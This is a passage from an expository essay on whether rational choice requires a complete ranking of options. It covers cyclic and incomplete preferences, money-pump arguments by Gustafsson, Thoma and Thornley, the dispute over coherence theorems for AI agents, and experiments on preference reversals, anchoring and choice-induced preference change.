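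The principle sounds obvious in Jitendranath's example, in which someone would study economics if limited to the social sciences but can see herself choosing philosophy over economics. It is less obvious once we notice that it ignores some comparisons. When the student adds political science to the menu, she compares it only with physics, which it beats, even though philosophy is also on the menu and beats political science. Levi's rule violates the principle as well. Under it, the graduate is allowed to choose A from A and B, and to choose C over A, but not to choose C from all three.

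Sandmann thinks the student's cycle leaves her undecided. People usually criticise cyclic preferences because others can exploit them through a series of trades, but she will choose a major only once. Her problem is justifying the choice to herself. Whichever subject she picks, she can name another she would prefer, so no option is best or even maximal. If she were indifferent between the three, all would be both best and maximal. She could ignore one subject and choose between the other two, but then she would leave out something that matters to her.

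The student may be only provisionally undecided. She might think of mathematics and find that it beats all three subjects. She might discover that philosophers can take classes on quantum theory and come to prefer philosophy to physics, which would break the cycle. Or she might satisfy herself that her choice needn't beat every alternative. If none of this works after long reflection, Sandmann calls her solidly undecided. Sandmann doesn't deny that her preferences may also be irrational, but considers that a separate question, which an observer asks about how well those preferences serve her.

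This account explains why a gap is better than a cycle, which is the reverse of Jitendranath's view. Once the graduate has chosen philosophy, there is no other career on her menu that she would have preferred, whereas the student would have preferred another option whatever the choice. Majority voting and other sensible procedures can produce cycles, as Jitendranath says, but that shows only how a reasonable person might come to have one, not that she may treat it as a tie.

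### What the choice reveals

If the graduate follows Sen's rule and chooses philosophy over law, we learn only that she does not prefer law. If she follows Levi's, we learn that she accepts at least one weighting on which philosophy does at least as well as law.

A series of such choices may mislead an observer. Suppose she chooses C over A on Monday, C over B on Tuesday, and A on Wednesday, when all three are available. Levi's rule allows each of these choices. But an observer who assumes that she has a single weighting will infer from Monday's choice that *w* is at most 0.4 and from Tuesday's that it is at least 0.6. Choosing A on Wednesday, when C was available, also contradicts Monday's choice under Samuelson's weak axiom. The observer will conclude that she is inconsistent or keeps changing her mind, though she may have had the same unresolved conflict all week. *Conditional Choice with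 a Vacuous Second Tier* points out that Levi's rule gives a person several orderings of the options, which generally disagree, rather than a single preference ordering.

Choices of this kind also count against the third premise of the original argument, that a ranking depends only on what a person chooses. The graduate has chosen philosophy over law, yet she does not rank philosophy higher. A behaviourist would have to say that she does, and would then struggle to explain why an extra $1,000 for law made no difference to her. She also has not given her reasons new weights that bind her in future, as Nozick supposed people do. She turned down law with the extra $1,000, but next week she may exchange philosophy for law without it.

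## Do the costs of inconsistent choices show that a ranking is needed?

Sen's rule lets the graduate trade law plus an extra $1,000 for philosophy, and later trade philosophy for law alone, losing $1,000. Many philosophers and economists defend rankings by pointing to losses like this. They argue that someone could offer a person without a ranking a series of trades that she finds acceptable but that leave her worse off by her own standards. Such a series is called a *money pump*.

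### The stamp collector

The basic idea comes from Frank Ramsey, and Donald Davidson and his colleagues developed it in 1955. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, a collector prefers stamp A to B, B to C, and C to A. She would pay 10 cents to exchange any stamp for one she prefers. She enters a shop with stamp A, and the dealer offers her one exchange after another.

| Exchange | Stamp she now has | Total paid |
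|---|---|---|
| None yet | A | Nothing |
| A for C | C | 10 cents |
| C for B | B | 20 cents |
| B for A | A | 30 cents |

She has her original stamp back and 30 cents less, and the dealer can start again.

The encyclopedia points out that the pump relies on two assumptions. The collector must be able to treat a stamp together with a sum of money as a single option, and she must always be willing to pay some further sum for the next exchange, however much she has already paid. The pump also requires that her preferences stay the same throughout and that she consider each offer as if it were the last.

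### Looking ahead

A collector who knows that the dealer will make exactly these three offers can reason backwards from the last one. If she had accepted the first two, she would have B and would exchange it for A. So accepting the second offer would leave her with A for 30 cents, while refusing it would leave her with C for 10 cents. She prefers C, so she would refuse. She accepts only the first offer, then, because she prefers getting C for 10 cents to keeping A for nothing.

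This reasoning, called *backward induction*, defeats the simple pump. But the dealer can change the offers, as Gustafsson (2022) shows in *Money-Pump Arguments*. Suppose the dealer announces three offers and will stop as soon as she accepts one.

1. She pays 10 cents and keeps A.
2. She exchanges A for B at no cost.
3. She exchanges A for C at no cost.

If she reached the third offer, she would take C. The second offer is therefore in effect a choice between B and C, and she would take B. That makes the first offer a choice between A less 10 cents and B. She would pay 10 cents to have A instead of B, so she pays. Looking ahead costs her 10 cents this time, because she could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three offers.

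Gustafsson sets out what the argument against cycles assumes. In plainer terms, the premises are:

- It is irrational to pay knowingly for something one could have kept for free.
- People predict their own later choices by backward induction, at least while they have done nothing irrational.
- If someone prefers one thing to another, some small cost would not change that.
- Whether a choice is rational depends only on what the person can still reach from that point.
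- The series of offers is possible.
- If certain preferences would force someone to act irrationally in some possible situation, they are irrational in every situation.

The last premise extends the argument to people who will never meet such a dealer. Sartre's student will choose between his mother and his country only once, and nobody will offer him a series of trades. If the objection to his preferences were that they will lead to a loss, he could reply that they won't. According to the last premise, though, the loss is only a symptom of something wrong with the preferences. *Risk*, a textbook chapter on expected utility, agrees that the real point is not about money. The collector follows a *dominated strategy*, meaning that another course of action open to her was better in some respect and worse in none.

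### What a trade shows about a preference

In the pump argument, we infer from the collector's preference for C over A that she will trade A for C when the dealer offers it. This inference is unreliable when other trades may follow. Suppose a second collector ranks C first, A second and B third. She has A, and the dealer will trade C only for B. She should trade A for B and then B for C. Someone who saw only the first trade would wrongly conclude that she prefers B to A.

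We can say which of two stamps she prefers before we know which exchanges will be available, if we mean which stamp she would rather end up with. If she could keep either A or B for good, she would keep A, whatever the dealer's terms. But we can't predict from this preference what she will do in the shop unless we also know the terms and how far ahead she plans. If we instead define her preferences by the exchanges she makes, they will change whenever the dealer's terms change, and we won't be able to distinguish the stamp she wants from one she takes only to trade for it. A ranking that is supposed to guide her choices has to be based on which stamp she would rather end up with.

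On that reading, the pump works only if we also assume that the stamp collector cares about what she ends up with and not about how she got there. A commuter pays every day to travel from home to work and back. She ends up where she started, with less money, but nobody has exploited her, because she wanted to be in different places at different times. If the stamp collector enjoys the exchanges, she too has got something for her 30 cents.

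In a related case from Gustafsson, someone prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and visiting Rome to mountaineering. But if the only options are mountaineering and staying at home, they prefer mountaineering, because staying at home would then be cowardly. These preferences don't form a cycle if staying at home as a coward is a different outcome from staying at home otherwise. But the stamp collector could escape in the same way by claiming that "A less 10 cents when I could have kept A" is a different outcome from "A less 10 cents". Gustafsson blocks this by treating two outcomes as different only if it can be rational to prefer one to the other. He thinks it can be rational to care about cowardice, but not about whether one could have kept a stamp for free. He therefore has to judge some preferences unreasonable before he can use the pump to show that any are.

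### A pump for incomplete preferences

The graduate's case is different because her preferences have a gap rather than a cycle. She prefers law with the extra $1,000 to law at the original salary, but she can't compare philosophy with either. If she trades law with the extra $1,000 for philosophy, and then philosophy for law at the original salary, neither trade goes against her preferences, yet she has lost $1,000 she could have kept.

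However, the graduate's preferences allow her to make both trades but don't require her to make either. She could stop at B, and then she would have lost nothing by her own standards. The stamp collector's preferences do require her to pay when she faces the revised offers.

Gustafsson tries to remove this difference. He argues that making both trades is irrational, so at least one of them must be. It can't be the second, because by then A-plus is no longer available and she does not prefer B to A, so it must be the first. He also holds that whether a choice is rational can't depend on what the person will in fact do later, so she shouldn't give up A-plus even if she would then keep B. More generally, she shouldn't pass up an option for a later choice between a worse version of it and something she doesn't prefer to it.

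With this rule he can build a money pump that forces her to pay. Suppose she has a job in law and can't compare it with one in philosophy, even if either costs her an extra $200. A recruiter announces the following offers and will stop when she accepts one.

| Offer | If she accepts | If she refuses | What the rule implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Law, less $100 | She gets offer 2 | Accept |
| 2 | Law, less $200 | She gets offer 3 | She may do either |
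| 3 | Philosophy | She gets offer 4 | Accept |
| 4 | Philosophy, less $100 | She keeps law | She may do either |

If she refused the third offer, she would pass up philosophy for a choice between law and philosophy less $100, so under the rule she must accept. The second offer is then a choice between law less $200 and philosophy. If she refused the first offer, she would pass up law less $100 for that choice, so she must accept and pay $100. She could have kept her job without paying anything by refusing every offer.

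The argument is weakest at this rule. If she knows that she would keep B after giving up A-plus for it, she risks nothing by giving up A-plus. Gustafsson replies that taking A afterwards would still not be irrational, so her certainty makes no difference. But people can reliably do one thing even when another would be equally rational. For example, someone can always take the left-hand path round a pond without thinking the right-hand path irrational.

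### Is the argument circular?

An outcome is a loss only relative to some preference. The collector is worse off with 30 cents less because she prefers more money, and the graduate is worse off with A because she prefers A-plus. The defence of rankings therefore has to assume a ranking of some options.

The money-pump argument would be circular if it assumed that people's preferences are complete and transitive. It assumes only that the person prefers one of two options that differ in a single respect, which she can do even if her other preferences have gaps or cycles. If we grant this, a pump that works can show that her preferences conflict in practice if she acts on each one as it comes up, but not which one to change. The collector could remove her cycle by reversing any one of her three preferences. Sartre's student could fill his gap by ranking his mother above his country or the reverse,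 and either ranking would protect him equally well.

Behaviourists have more difficulty explaining why the collector has lost anything. She chose every exchange, and the dealer never offered her a direct choice between A and A less 30 cents. We are confident that she would keep the 30 cents if he offered it. But then we are relying on a hypothetical choice to show that her three actual choices were bad for her.

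Thoma (2024), in *Preferences: What We Can and Can't Do with Them*, offers a better explanation. She points out that someone could conceivably prefer having A and paying a small sum to having A without paying. If preferences were the only standard of practical rationality, that person ought to pay. Thoma thinks the preference would be a mistake by the person's own standards, since the payment is a pure loss. In her view, people usually begin deliberating with attitudes to particular features of the options, such as money or pain, and form preferences between whole options near the end. These attitudes can determine what counts as a loss without presupposing the ranking that the argument is meant to defend. But they also allow people to recognise and avoid some losses before they have any ranking.

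### Sticking to a plan

The stamp collector could decide at the start to refuse all three revised offers, and then do so. She would keep A and pay nothing. Philosophers call this *resolute choice*. Gustafsson objects that when the third offer comes, she prefers C to A, and it would be irrational to follow a plan that she now prefers to abandon. She might change her preferences when she adopts the plan, so that she no longer prefers C to A. But then her preferences no longer form a cycle, so she can't use the plan to defend having one.

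*Money Pump with Foresight* (2000) accepts that nobody can exploit a resolute chooser but argues that rationality doesn't require people to be resolute, because rationality applies to actions locally, not globally. Even if that is right, the collector only needs rationality to *allow* her to stick to her plan. Isaac Levi rejected the whole approach because he thought practical arguments about choices spread over time had no validity. *Levi on Money Pumps and Diachronic Dutch-Book Arguments* (2006) disputes his view.

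Thoma makes acting against a preference look less strange. A person with cyclic preferences has to do it anyway when she chooses from all three stamps at once, just as Sandmann's student must when she picks a major. Thoma suggests a rule from the theory of tournaments that forbids choosing a "covered" option. Option X *covers* option Y if the person prefers X to Y and also prefers X to everything she prefers Y to. The collector prefers A less 10 cents to B but to nothing else on offer. She prefers A to both of these, so A covers A less 10 cents. Nothing covers A, B or C, so the rule allows her to choose any of them.

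If she applies this rule to every outcome she could have reached in the whole series, she must not pay. Gustafsson considers applying the same rule only to the outcomes still available. In the original pump, once A is gone, the rule then allows her to exchange B for A minus a small payment. The disagreement is over whether she may still take into account options she has already given up.

Thoma was replying to Chrisoula Andreou, who also thinks people with cyclic preferences can be rational if they sometimes act against them. Andreou's main example is Warren Quinn's self-torturer, who has a device in his body with settings from 0 to 1,000. Each week he may turn it up by one setting, which earns him $10,000 and increases his pain negligibly, but he may never turn it down. He prefers each setting to the one before it, but at the last setting he would give back all the money to return to 0.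 Andreou thinks he needs judgments such as "good" and "terrible" to know when to stop. Thoma replies that his preferences may be enough. He would probably prefer a mild setting with a fair amount of money to the last setting, and also to every setting he likes less than the last. The mild setting would then cover the last one, so he should stop before reaching the last setting.

### Remembering what one gave up

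In *There are no coherence theorems* (2023), the philosopher Elliott Thornley proposes that people with gaps in their rankings should never choose an option they consider worse than one they have already turned down. The paper is mainly about artificial intelligence, but the rule would work for the graduate too. Once she has given up A-plus for B, she should refuse A, because she considers it worse than A-plus.

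Unlike the resolute stamp collector, she never has to act against her preferences. Suppose the rule forbids A because she gave up A-plus, but allows another option, D. If she preferred A to D, by transitivity she would prefer A-plus to D, and the rule would forbid D too. So she never prefers a forbidden option to a permitted one. If she knows all the offers in advance, the rule also always leaves her an option, because she would not have given up A-plus for a set of options that were all worse. The proof assumes that her strict preferences are transitive, so it doesn't apply to the stamp collector.

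Thornley compares this rule with one from John Wentworth, under which people trade only when they prefer what they will get to what they have. Wentworth's rule also stops the graduate from going from A-plus to A. But if she started with A and could trade it for B and then B for A-plus, she would not make the first trade.

Gustafsson replies that A-plus is a sunk cost once the graduate has given it up. But people who honour sunk costs usually do something they would rather not, such as sitting through a bad film because they paid for the ticket. The graduate, however, keeps philosophy, which she likes no less than law. Her preferences leave her free to choose either, and she uses her memory to decide. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* raises a similar objection to his argument against cycles. If a good memory and Thornley's rule protect her just as well as a ranking would, the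 pump for gaps does not show that she needs one.

### The dispute over coherence theorems

Thornley was criticising an argument that advanced AI systems will act as if they maximise expected utility, the average utility of the possible outcomes weighted by their probabilities. According to the argument, "coherence theorems" prove that agents that don't act this way are liable to follow dominated strategies, which advanced systems will avoid. Grace (2021) had defended a related view in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, but granted that the situations in which incoherent agents lose out may never arise.

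Thornley checked the theorems people usually cite and found none that proves the first step. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences fit expected utility exactly when they meet four conditions, including completeness and transitivity, but their theorem isn't about losses. "Dutch book" arguments concern sure losses, but they restrict an agent's degrees of belief, not its preferences. The complete class theorem concerns dominated strategies, but it assumes that preferences are complete and transitive.

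Several commenters on the post objected that its title depends on a narrow definition of "coherence theorem", and one doubted that anyone had made so strong a claim. The complaint about the title is fair, but it doesn't affect the counterexample. An agent with a gap in its preferences can't be maximising expected utility, yet it can always avoid dominated strategies if it follows Thornley's rule and knows what offers are coming. One can still prove theorems of this kind by first specifying what the agent cares about. Wentworth (2024), in *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, assumes that the agent values only the state of the world at some final time, which excludes cases like the commuter's.

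Thornley has a practical reason to defend incomplete preferences. He hopes that dropping the assumption of completeness will make it easier to design a capable AI system that lets people correct it.

### How past choices can produce a ranking

One commenter raised the more serious difficulty that an agent following Thornley's rule may have incomplete preferences, but after enough choices will look from the outside as if its preferences were complete. Another argued that decision theory deals only with behaviour, so for its purposes the agent's preferences *are* complete.

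Thornley replied to the first that he was still working out his view, and to the second that we can't interpret behaviour until we know what the agent's preferences are about. For example, suppose an agent pays to exchange vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate, and chocolate for vanilla. It follows a dominated strategy if it cares about flavours, but not if it cares about sequences of trades.

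The graduate's case shows how the first commenter could be right. Suppose she turns down two law jobs in order to stay in philosophy.

| Job she turns down | Law jobs she will refuse from then on |
|---|---|
| Law with an extra $1,000 | Any with less than $1,000 extra |
| Law with an extra $3,000 | Any with less than $3,000 extra |

Before these choices, she could have taken law at the original salary. Now she behaves as if she ranked philosophy above any law job with less than $3,000 extra. If she had instead given up philosophy for law, she would now refuse any worse-paid job in philosophy but could still accept law with a smaller bonus. The same gap would have led to different behaviour, and an observer would have inferred a different ranking. As with Winifred, who built a ranking from her past choices, there is no circularity here, but her first choice was not based on a ranking.

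Thornley's rule doesn't guarantee that she will end up with a ranking. Suppose the firm offers the extra $3,000 again and this time she accepts. The rule allows this, since the job is no worse than the one she turned down. Later the firm raises its offer to $5,000 extra, and she goes back to philosophy, which the rule also allows. She has chosen law with $3,000 extra over philosophy, and philosophy over law with $5,000 extra. No ranking on which she prefers more pay for the same job fits both choices, yet she has never ended up with anything worse than an option she gave up. To make a ranking out of her choices, she would also have to treat them as precedents, as Nozick suggested, but she can avoid being pumped without doing that.

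## Do experiments find a ranking before the choice or after it?

An agent that follows Thornley's rule can look as if it has a ranking simply because it remembers what it has turned down. Psychologists and economists have studied whether people acquire rankings in a similar way. Some experiments test whether people rank options before being asked to, and others test whether choosing between options changes how people rank them. The results bear mostly on what a preference is and what explains a choice, and much less on what makes a choice reasonable.

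### Choosing a bet and pricing it

A person who already ranks two bets should choose the one she ranks higher and also put a higher price on it. Lichtenstein and Slovic (1971), in *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions*, designed pairs of bets for which they expected people's choices and prices to disagree. In one pair, the safer bet offered a 99 percent chance of winning $4 and a 1 percent chance of losing $1. The long shot offered a 33 percent chance of winning $16 and a 67 percent chance of losing $2. On average the bets are worth almost the same, $3.95 and $3.94.

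Students first chose which bet in each pair they would rather play. Later they priced the bets one at a time. In the first and third experiments they named the lowest price at which they would sell each bet, and in the second the highest price they would pay for it. They played the bets only in the third experiment, on a roulette wheel, for real money.

| Experiment | Of those who chose the safer bet, share who priced the long shot higher | Of those who chose the long shot, share who priced the safer bet higher |
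|---|---|---|
| 1 (173 students, selling prices) | 83% | 6% |
| 2 (66 students, buying prices) | 51% | 27% |
| 3 (14 students, selling prices, real money) | 56% | 11% |

The students might just have answered carelessly. To test this, the researchers assumed that a student truly prefers the safer bet with probability *p*, and that students give the wrong answer at one rate when choosing and at another when pricing. The proportions of the four possible pairs of answers then determine *p*(1 − *p*). That product can't exceed 1/4, but it came out between 0.27 and 0.32, so random error alone can't explain the reversals. Indifference doesn't explain them either, because in the first experiment students who reversed had reported preferences just as strong as students who didn't.

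The researchers think people price an attractive bet by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting down, usually too little. When people choose between two bets, they have no such starting point and can compare the chances directly. Lichtenstein and Slovic later found the same reversals among casino patrons in Las Vegas (*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling*).

Someone who reverses in this way is open to a money pump, a series of trades that they would accept one by one but that together leave them worse off. Lichtenstein and Slovic published part of an interview with one student in the third experiment. Three times he chose a near-certain 400 points over a long shot at 1,600, yet he finally priced the safer bet at 400 and the long shot at 550. A researcher who owned both bets could sell him the long shot for 550 points, exchange it for the safer bet, and buy that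 back for 400. The student would end up with no bet and 150 fewer points. Of the eleven students interviewed, six changed an answer after a little persuasion, three only after hearing about such a pump, and two not at all. One student said he used "two different models" for choosing and pricing and would keep both.

These results make it hard to define preference by choice. Naming a binding price is a choice too, so the same student's choices rank the safer bet both above and below the long shot. A behaviourist could treat "the long shot when I price it" and "the long shot when I compare it" as different options, but then nobody's prices could conflict with their choices between bets.

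A mentalist can reply that the student has a ranking and that prices measure it badly. In the first experiment, students priced the long shots an average of $3.56 above what they were worth, and the safer bets only 7 cents below. But choices also reflected only some features of the bets. In the second experiment, the amount people could lose strongly affected their choices but had no effect on their prices, while the relative size of the prizes affected their prices but not their choices. If a ranking lies behind both, neither choices nor prices measure it well.

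### Prices from a social security number

In *Coherent Arbitrariness* (2003), Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec asked whether people know what ordinary things are worth to them. They showed 55 business students six products, including wine, chocolates and a cordless keyboard. The students first said whether they would buy each product for a dollar amount equal to the last two digits of their social security numbers. They then stated the most they would pay, knowing that one of these answers might commit them to a purchase.

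Students whose digits were in the top fifth offered an average of $56 for the keyboard, while those in the bottom fifth offered $16. Each fifth contained only about eleven people, so the exact ratio isn't reliable, but the digits affected the offers for all six products. Even so, more than 95 percent of the students valued the keyboard above a cordless trackball and the rare wine above the average one. They seemed to know which wine they liked better without knowing how much either was worth to them.

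To rule out the possibility that the students merely lacked information about the products, the researchers played 132 students a 30-second high-pitched scream. They asked some whether they would listen again for 10 cents, and others whether they would for 50 cents. All of them then named the smallest payment they would accept to hear it for 10, 30 or 60 seconds. Those who had considered 10 cents asked for 40 cents on average, and those who had considered 50 cents asked for 60. Both groups wanted more money for longer sounds. The difference between the groups didn't shrink over nine rounds, although by then they knew the sound well.

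In another experiment, people heard three sounds and considered a different amount of money for each, either 10, 50 and then 90 cents or the reverse. The first amount influenced them more than the latest one. By the third sound everyone had considered all three amounts, but those who had started with 90 cents asked for 63 cents on average, compared with 45 cents for those who had started with 10.

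Ariely and colleagues suggest that people begin with a range of acceptable prices. Someone might be willing to pay anything from $5 to $30 for an average bottle of wine. If she is asked whether she would pay $25, her answer is largely arbitrary, but it then becomes a precedent. If she says yes, she will also pay $25 for a better bottle. This resembles Nozick's account, in which a decision fixes weights that the person's reasons had left open, except that here an irrelevant number can influence the decision.

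They also point out that a person who, like Winifred, remembers all her choices and accepts transitivity will never violate it. Her purchases could then pass Afriat's test, even though an economist would have fitted a different utility function if somebody had asked her a different first question. Consistent choices are therefore weak evidence that she had a ranking before she began to choose.

### Preferences people bring with them

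Many everyday preferences seem much more stable than this. A woman who has drunk tea every morning for thirty years doesn't have to invent her preference for tea over coffee when a waiter asks. The experimenters also tested bets of nearly equal value and payments for unfamiliar noises, where they were most likely to find instability. In *How Choice Affects and Reflects Preferences* (2010), Chen and Risen had students rank fifteen art prints twice in one session. The two rankings had an average correlation of 0.86, where 1 would mean they were identical.

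The anchoring experiments partly support this reply. In one, students thought about their social security numbers, set a price for an annoying sound, then ranked the sound among other annoyances, such as missing a bus or finding that the milk had gone off. The digits changed the price but not the ranking. One could conclude that people rank experiences stably and are only unsure how to price them.

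The ranking is less stable than that conclusion suggests. In their last experiment, which involved no prices, Ariely and colleagues offered people a choice between drinking a mixture of vinegar and Gatorade and listening to the noise. They first asked half the people whether they would prefer a medium drink or one minute of noise, and the other half whether they would prefer a medium drink or three minutes. The first group would then tolerate 82 seconds of noise on average to avoid the drink, and the second 162 seconds. So for a typical person in each group, two minutes of noise was worse than the drink in the first group and better in the second. *Tom Sawyer and the construction of value* also argues that people may not reliably know whether even a familiar experience is pleasant.

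Choices between ordinary snacks change over time too. In *Value construction through sequential sampling explains serial dependencies in decision making*, people saw some pairs of snacks twice in a session, and were less likely to pick the same snack both times when more choices came in between. The paper concludes that preferences aren't fixed even within a session. People may also repeat a recent choice because they remember it, but in either case a single choice imperfectly predicts what someone will choose an hour later.

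The evidence fits the view that people have incomplete preferences before they choose. A person may rank good wine above bad and tea above vinegar, but not have decided how much noise is as bad as a drink of vinegar. An irrelevant influence can determine that comparison without changing her other rankings. If so, the premise that a ranking depends only on choice is wrong for the pairs she had already ranked and closer to the truth for those she hadn't.

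### Neurons that track value

If people or animals rank options before choosing, the ranking might be detectable in the brain. For *Neurons in the Orbitofrontal Cortex Encode Economic Value* (2006), Camillo Padoa-Schioppa and John Assad recorded from single neurons in monkeys choosing between two juices. The researchers varied the amounts from trial to trial, so they could work out an exchange rate between the juices. If a monkey chooses one drop of A as often as three drops of B, for example, a drop of A is worth three drops of B to it.

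Padoa-Schioppa and Assad recorded neurons in the orbitofrontal cortex, a region just above the eyes, while monkeys chose between juices. Some neurons fired in proportion to the value of one of the juices offered. Others tracked the value of the juice the monkey chose, and a third group responded to which juice it chose. The activity didn't depend on whether a juice appeared on the left or the right, or on how the monkey moved to choose it. They concluded that the monkeys were choosing between goods rather than between movements, and that these neurons were good candidates for assigning the values on which the choices were based.

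This is the most direct evidence for the mentalist's view that a ranking exists in the chooser and helps to cause the choice. But the researchers derived their scale of value from the monkeys' choices. Within a single pairing, a neuron that tracks the value of juice A is hard to distinguish from one that tracks the number of drops of A. The neurons that track the value of the chosen juice put both juices on a common scale, but their activity depends on which juice the monkey picks, so it can't simply be the comparison that led to the choice.

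In *The Case Against Economic Values in the Orbitofrontal Cortex (or Anywhere Else in the Brain)* (2021), Benjamin Hayden and Yael Niv doubt that the brain normally chooses by computing values on a common scale. They argue that neurons whose activity varies with value may be tracking something correlated with it, such as how much attention an option attracts. Animals could also learn a *policy*, a rule for what to do in each situation, directly from what has worked before. A monkey with a good policy would take three drops of B as readily as one of A without representing the value of either. People may likewise use rules of thumb that compare options one feature at a time, such as taking the bet with the better chance of winning, without producing an overall score.

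Hayden and Niv's case resembles Samuelson's ball, which rolls "as if" minimising something. The case leaves open whether the monkey prefers A. If a preference is a disposition to choose, as Guala holds, then a learned policy can be a preference, and it exists before the choice it produces. Their argument counts against the stronger idea that the monkey looks up a value for each option and takes the larger. Neural recordings could support that idea only if researchers could separate value from everything that varies with it, including the animal's readiness to act.

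### Rating, choosing and rating again

Other experiments ask people for a ranking first and then test whether a choice changes it. In 1956 the psychologist Jack Brehm asked people to rate household appliances, let them choose between two, and then asked them to rate the appliances again. The chosen appliance's rating tended to rise and the rejected one's to fall. Psychologists call this *spread* and measure it by adding the chosen item's rise to the rejected item's fall.

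Brehm was a student of Leon Festinger, whose theory of *cognitive dissonance* holds that people feel discomfort when their thoughts and actions don't fit together. Someone who gave up a good toaster for a coffee maker can relieve the discomfort by deciding that the toaster wasn't so good. *On the mathematics of the free-choice paradigm* (2018) explains that researchers who use ratings usually offer two items that a person rated similarly and highly, because a hard decision should produce more dissonance. Dozens of experiments with this design, called the *free-choice paradigm*, found spread, and for half a century psychologists took it as evidence that choosing changes preferences.

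Chen and Risen showed that the design can produce spread even when preferences don't change. Suppose a person's true values for two items are 6 and 4, but she makes small errors in her first ratings and gives both a 5. She then chooses the item she likes better. Her second ratings happen to be accurate, so the ratings spread from 5 and 5 to 6 and 4.

| | Chosen item | Rejected item |
|---|---|---|
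| True value throughout | 6 | 4 |
| First rating | 5 | 5 |
| Second rating | 6 | 4 |
| Change in rating | +1 | −1 |

The spread is 2 points, though her liking for the two items did not change. Her choice revealed something about her preference that her first ratings had not.

The problem can arise even if not all errors go this way. Suppose many people initially rate A *d* points above B, and their tastes stay the same.

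1. On average, one might expect them to rate A above B by *d* points again.
2. People who choose A probably like it more, relative to B, than people who choose B. So the average gap in their second ratings will be larger than *d*, while for those who choose B it will be smaller than *d*.
3. For the first group, the chosen item has gained on the rejected one. The same is true of the second group, because for them B is the chosen item.

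So everyone's results add to the average spread, although nobody's preferences have changed. In *Choice-induced preference change and the free-choice paradigm*, Alós-Ferrer and Shi argue that the theorem is mathematically incorrect as Chen and Risen stated it, though one can recover part of it. The first step is certainly open to doubt, because people who have overrated an item tend to rate it lower the next time, and gaps between items can therefore shrink without any change in taste. But in Chen and Risen's experiments, the two prints stayed about two places apart on average among people who hadn't yet chosen between them, so the step was close to true there.

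Many researchers had used a comparison group that rated the items twice without choosing. They often excluded from the choosing group anyone who picked the item they had first rated lower, about a quarter of participants. The comparison group doesn't solve the problem, because the excluded people's second ratings would probably have moved the other way, and similar people stayed in the comparison group.

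The objection also applies to an experiment with four-year-olds. Louisa Egan, Laurie Santos and Paul Bloom (2007) let each child choose between two stickers the child seemed to like equally, and then between the rejected sticker and a third sticker. The children took the rejected sticker only 37 percent of the time, and the researchers concluded that rejecting it had made them like it less. But if a child has a stable ranking of stickers A, B and C and chooses A over B, the ranking must be ABC, ACB or CAB. C is above B in two of these, so if all three are equally likely, the child should take B only a third of the time, even if its preferences never change. *Do Choices Affect Preferences?* also rejects the usual interpretation of such experiments, and reports a new experiment in which participants explicitly compared the items. It found no evidence that choosing changed their preferences.

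### Choices made after both rankings

To separate the two explanations, Chen and Risen asked students to rank fifteen art prints twice. One group chose between their seventh- and ninth-ranked prints after the first ranking, as in the traditional design. The other group made the same choice only after the second ranking. They didn't know it was coming, so it couldn't have affected either ranking, and any spread they showed had to come from what the choice revealed.

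| Average spread, in places | Chose before the second ranking | Chose after the second ranking |
|---|---|---|
| First study (80 students) | 2.20 | 1.75 |
| Second study (100 students) | 1.94 | 0.94 |

Most of the spread in the first study was therefore an artefact, and the remaining difference could easily have been due to chance. Students in that study made twelve choices and expected to receive only one of the posters they chose, so perhaps they had little to rationalise. In the second study, students knew they would receive the print they chose, and the difference between the groups was larger, but still just short of the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.06).

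The second group is a good control only if people make the same kind of choice before and after the second ranking. If tastes drift, as the snack experiment suggests, a print that someone likes for the moment may do well in both the second ranking and the choice that follows. That would increase the control group's spread and hide part of the effect of choosing. Chen and Risen checked how often the choices in the first study contradicted the rankings and found little difference between the groups, so any bias was probably small.

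Researchers were slow to adopt corrected designs. Izuma and Murayama (2013), in *Choice-Induced Preference Change in the Free-Choice Paradigm*, complained that studies with the uncorrected design were still appearing. Enisman, Shpitzer and Kleiman (2021), in *Choice changes preferences, not merely reflects them*, later combined 43 studies that used corrected designs, with 2,191 participants in total. They found an average effect of 0.40 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.32 to 0.49) and no evidence that unpublished failures explained it.

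An effect of 0.40 means that a randomly picked person who has made the choice will show more spread than a randomly picked person from a control group about 61 percent of the time. Chen and Risen's second study found a similar difference between its groups, one place in the ranking or 0.38 standard deviations. They would have needed about a hundred students in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting an effect of 0.40, but they had fifty. Their objection to the old evidence was right, but choosing does seem to change preferences by a modest amount.

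### Choices that reveal nothing

In 2010, Tali Sharot, Cristina Velasquez and Raymond Dolan used a different way to avoid the artefact, a *blind choice*. *I Choose, Therefore I Like* describes the method. Participants rated some options, then made choices between what they believed were pairs of those options, flashed too quickly to see. The pairs were actually dummies, and participants found out only afterwards which option they had supposedly picked. When they rated the options again, they gave higher ratings to those they believed they had chosen. Ratings did not rise in this way when participants believed that a computer had chosen.

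Participants couldn't have followed their preferences here, so their choices can't have revealed any. In the example with true values of 6 and 4, a blind choice would pick each item half the time, giving a spread of +2 for the better item and −2 for the worse one. The average spread would be zero unless the choice itself had an effect. *When Flexibility Is Stable* notes that Risen and Chen accept this method as an answer to their objection.

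The result still allows two interpretations. Participants may have come to like an option more because they had chosen it. Or they may have thought their unconscious mind had picked the option because they liked it, and revised their opinion of their own tastes. The second would be a sensible inference from a false belief, and it would also explain why a computer's choice had no effect. The ratings don't show whether the participants' preferences changed or only their beliefs about them. The same ambiguity arises if Sartre's student stays with his mother and then concludes that he must have loved her all along.

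Several findings suggest that choices can change preferences without elaborate self-justification. *When Not Choosing Leads to Not Liking* reports seven experiments, with 189 infants who couldn't yet talk, on whether choosing shapes what they like. Researchers have also had trouble reproducing a related result that is often cited as evidence for dissonance theory. In the *induced-compliance* experiment, people write an essay against their own opinion. Those who felt free to refuse are supposed to move towards the essay's opinion more than those who felt they had no choice. In *When Replication Fails*, Sleegers et al. (2024) discuss their own failed attempt to repeat this experiment in many laboratories, although *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control* suggests that the laboratory setting and other features of the method might explain the failure. The failure doesn't undermine the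 corrected free-choice experiments, which use a different design, but it does make dissonance a less secure explanation of their results.

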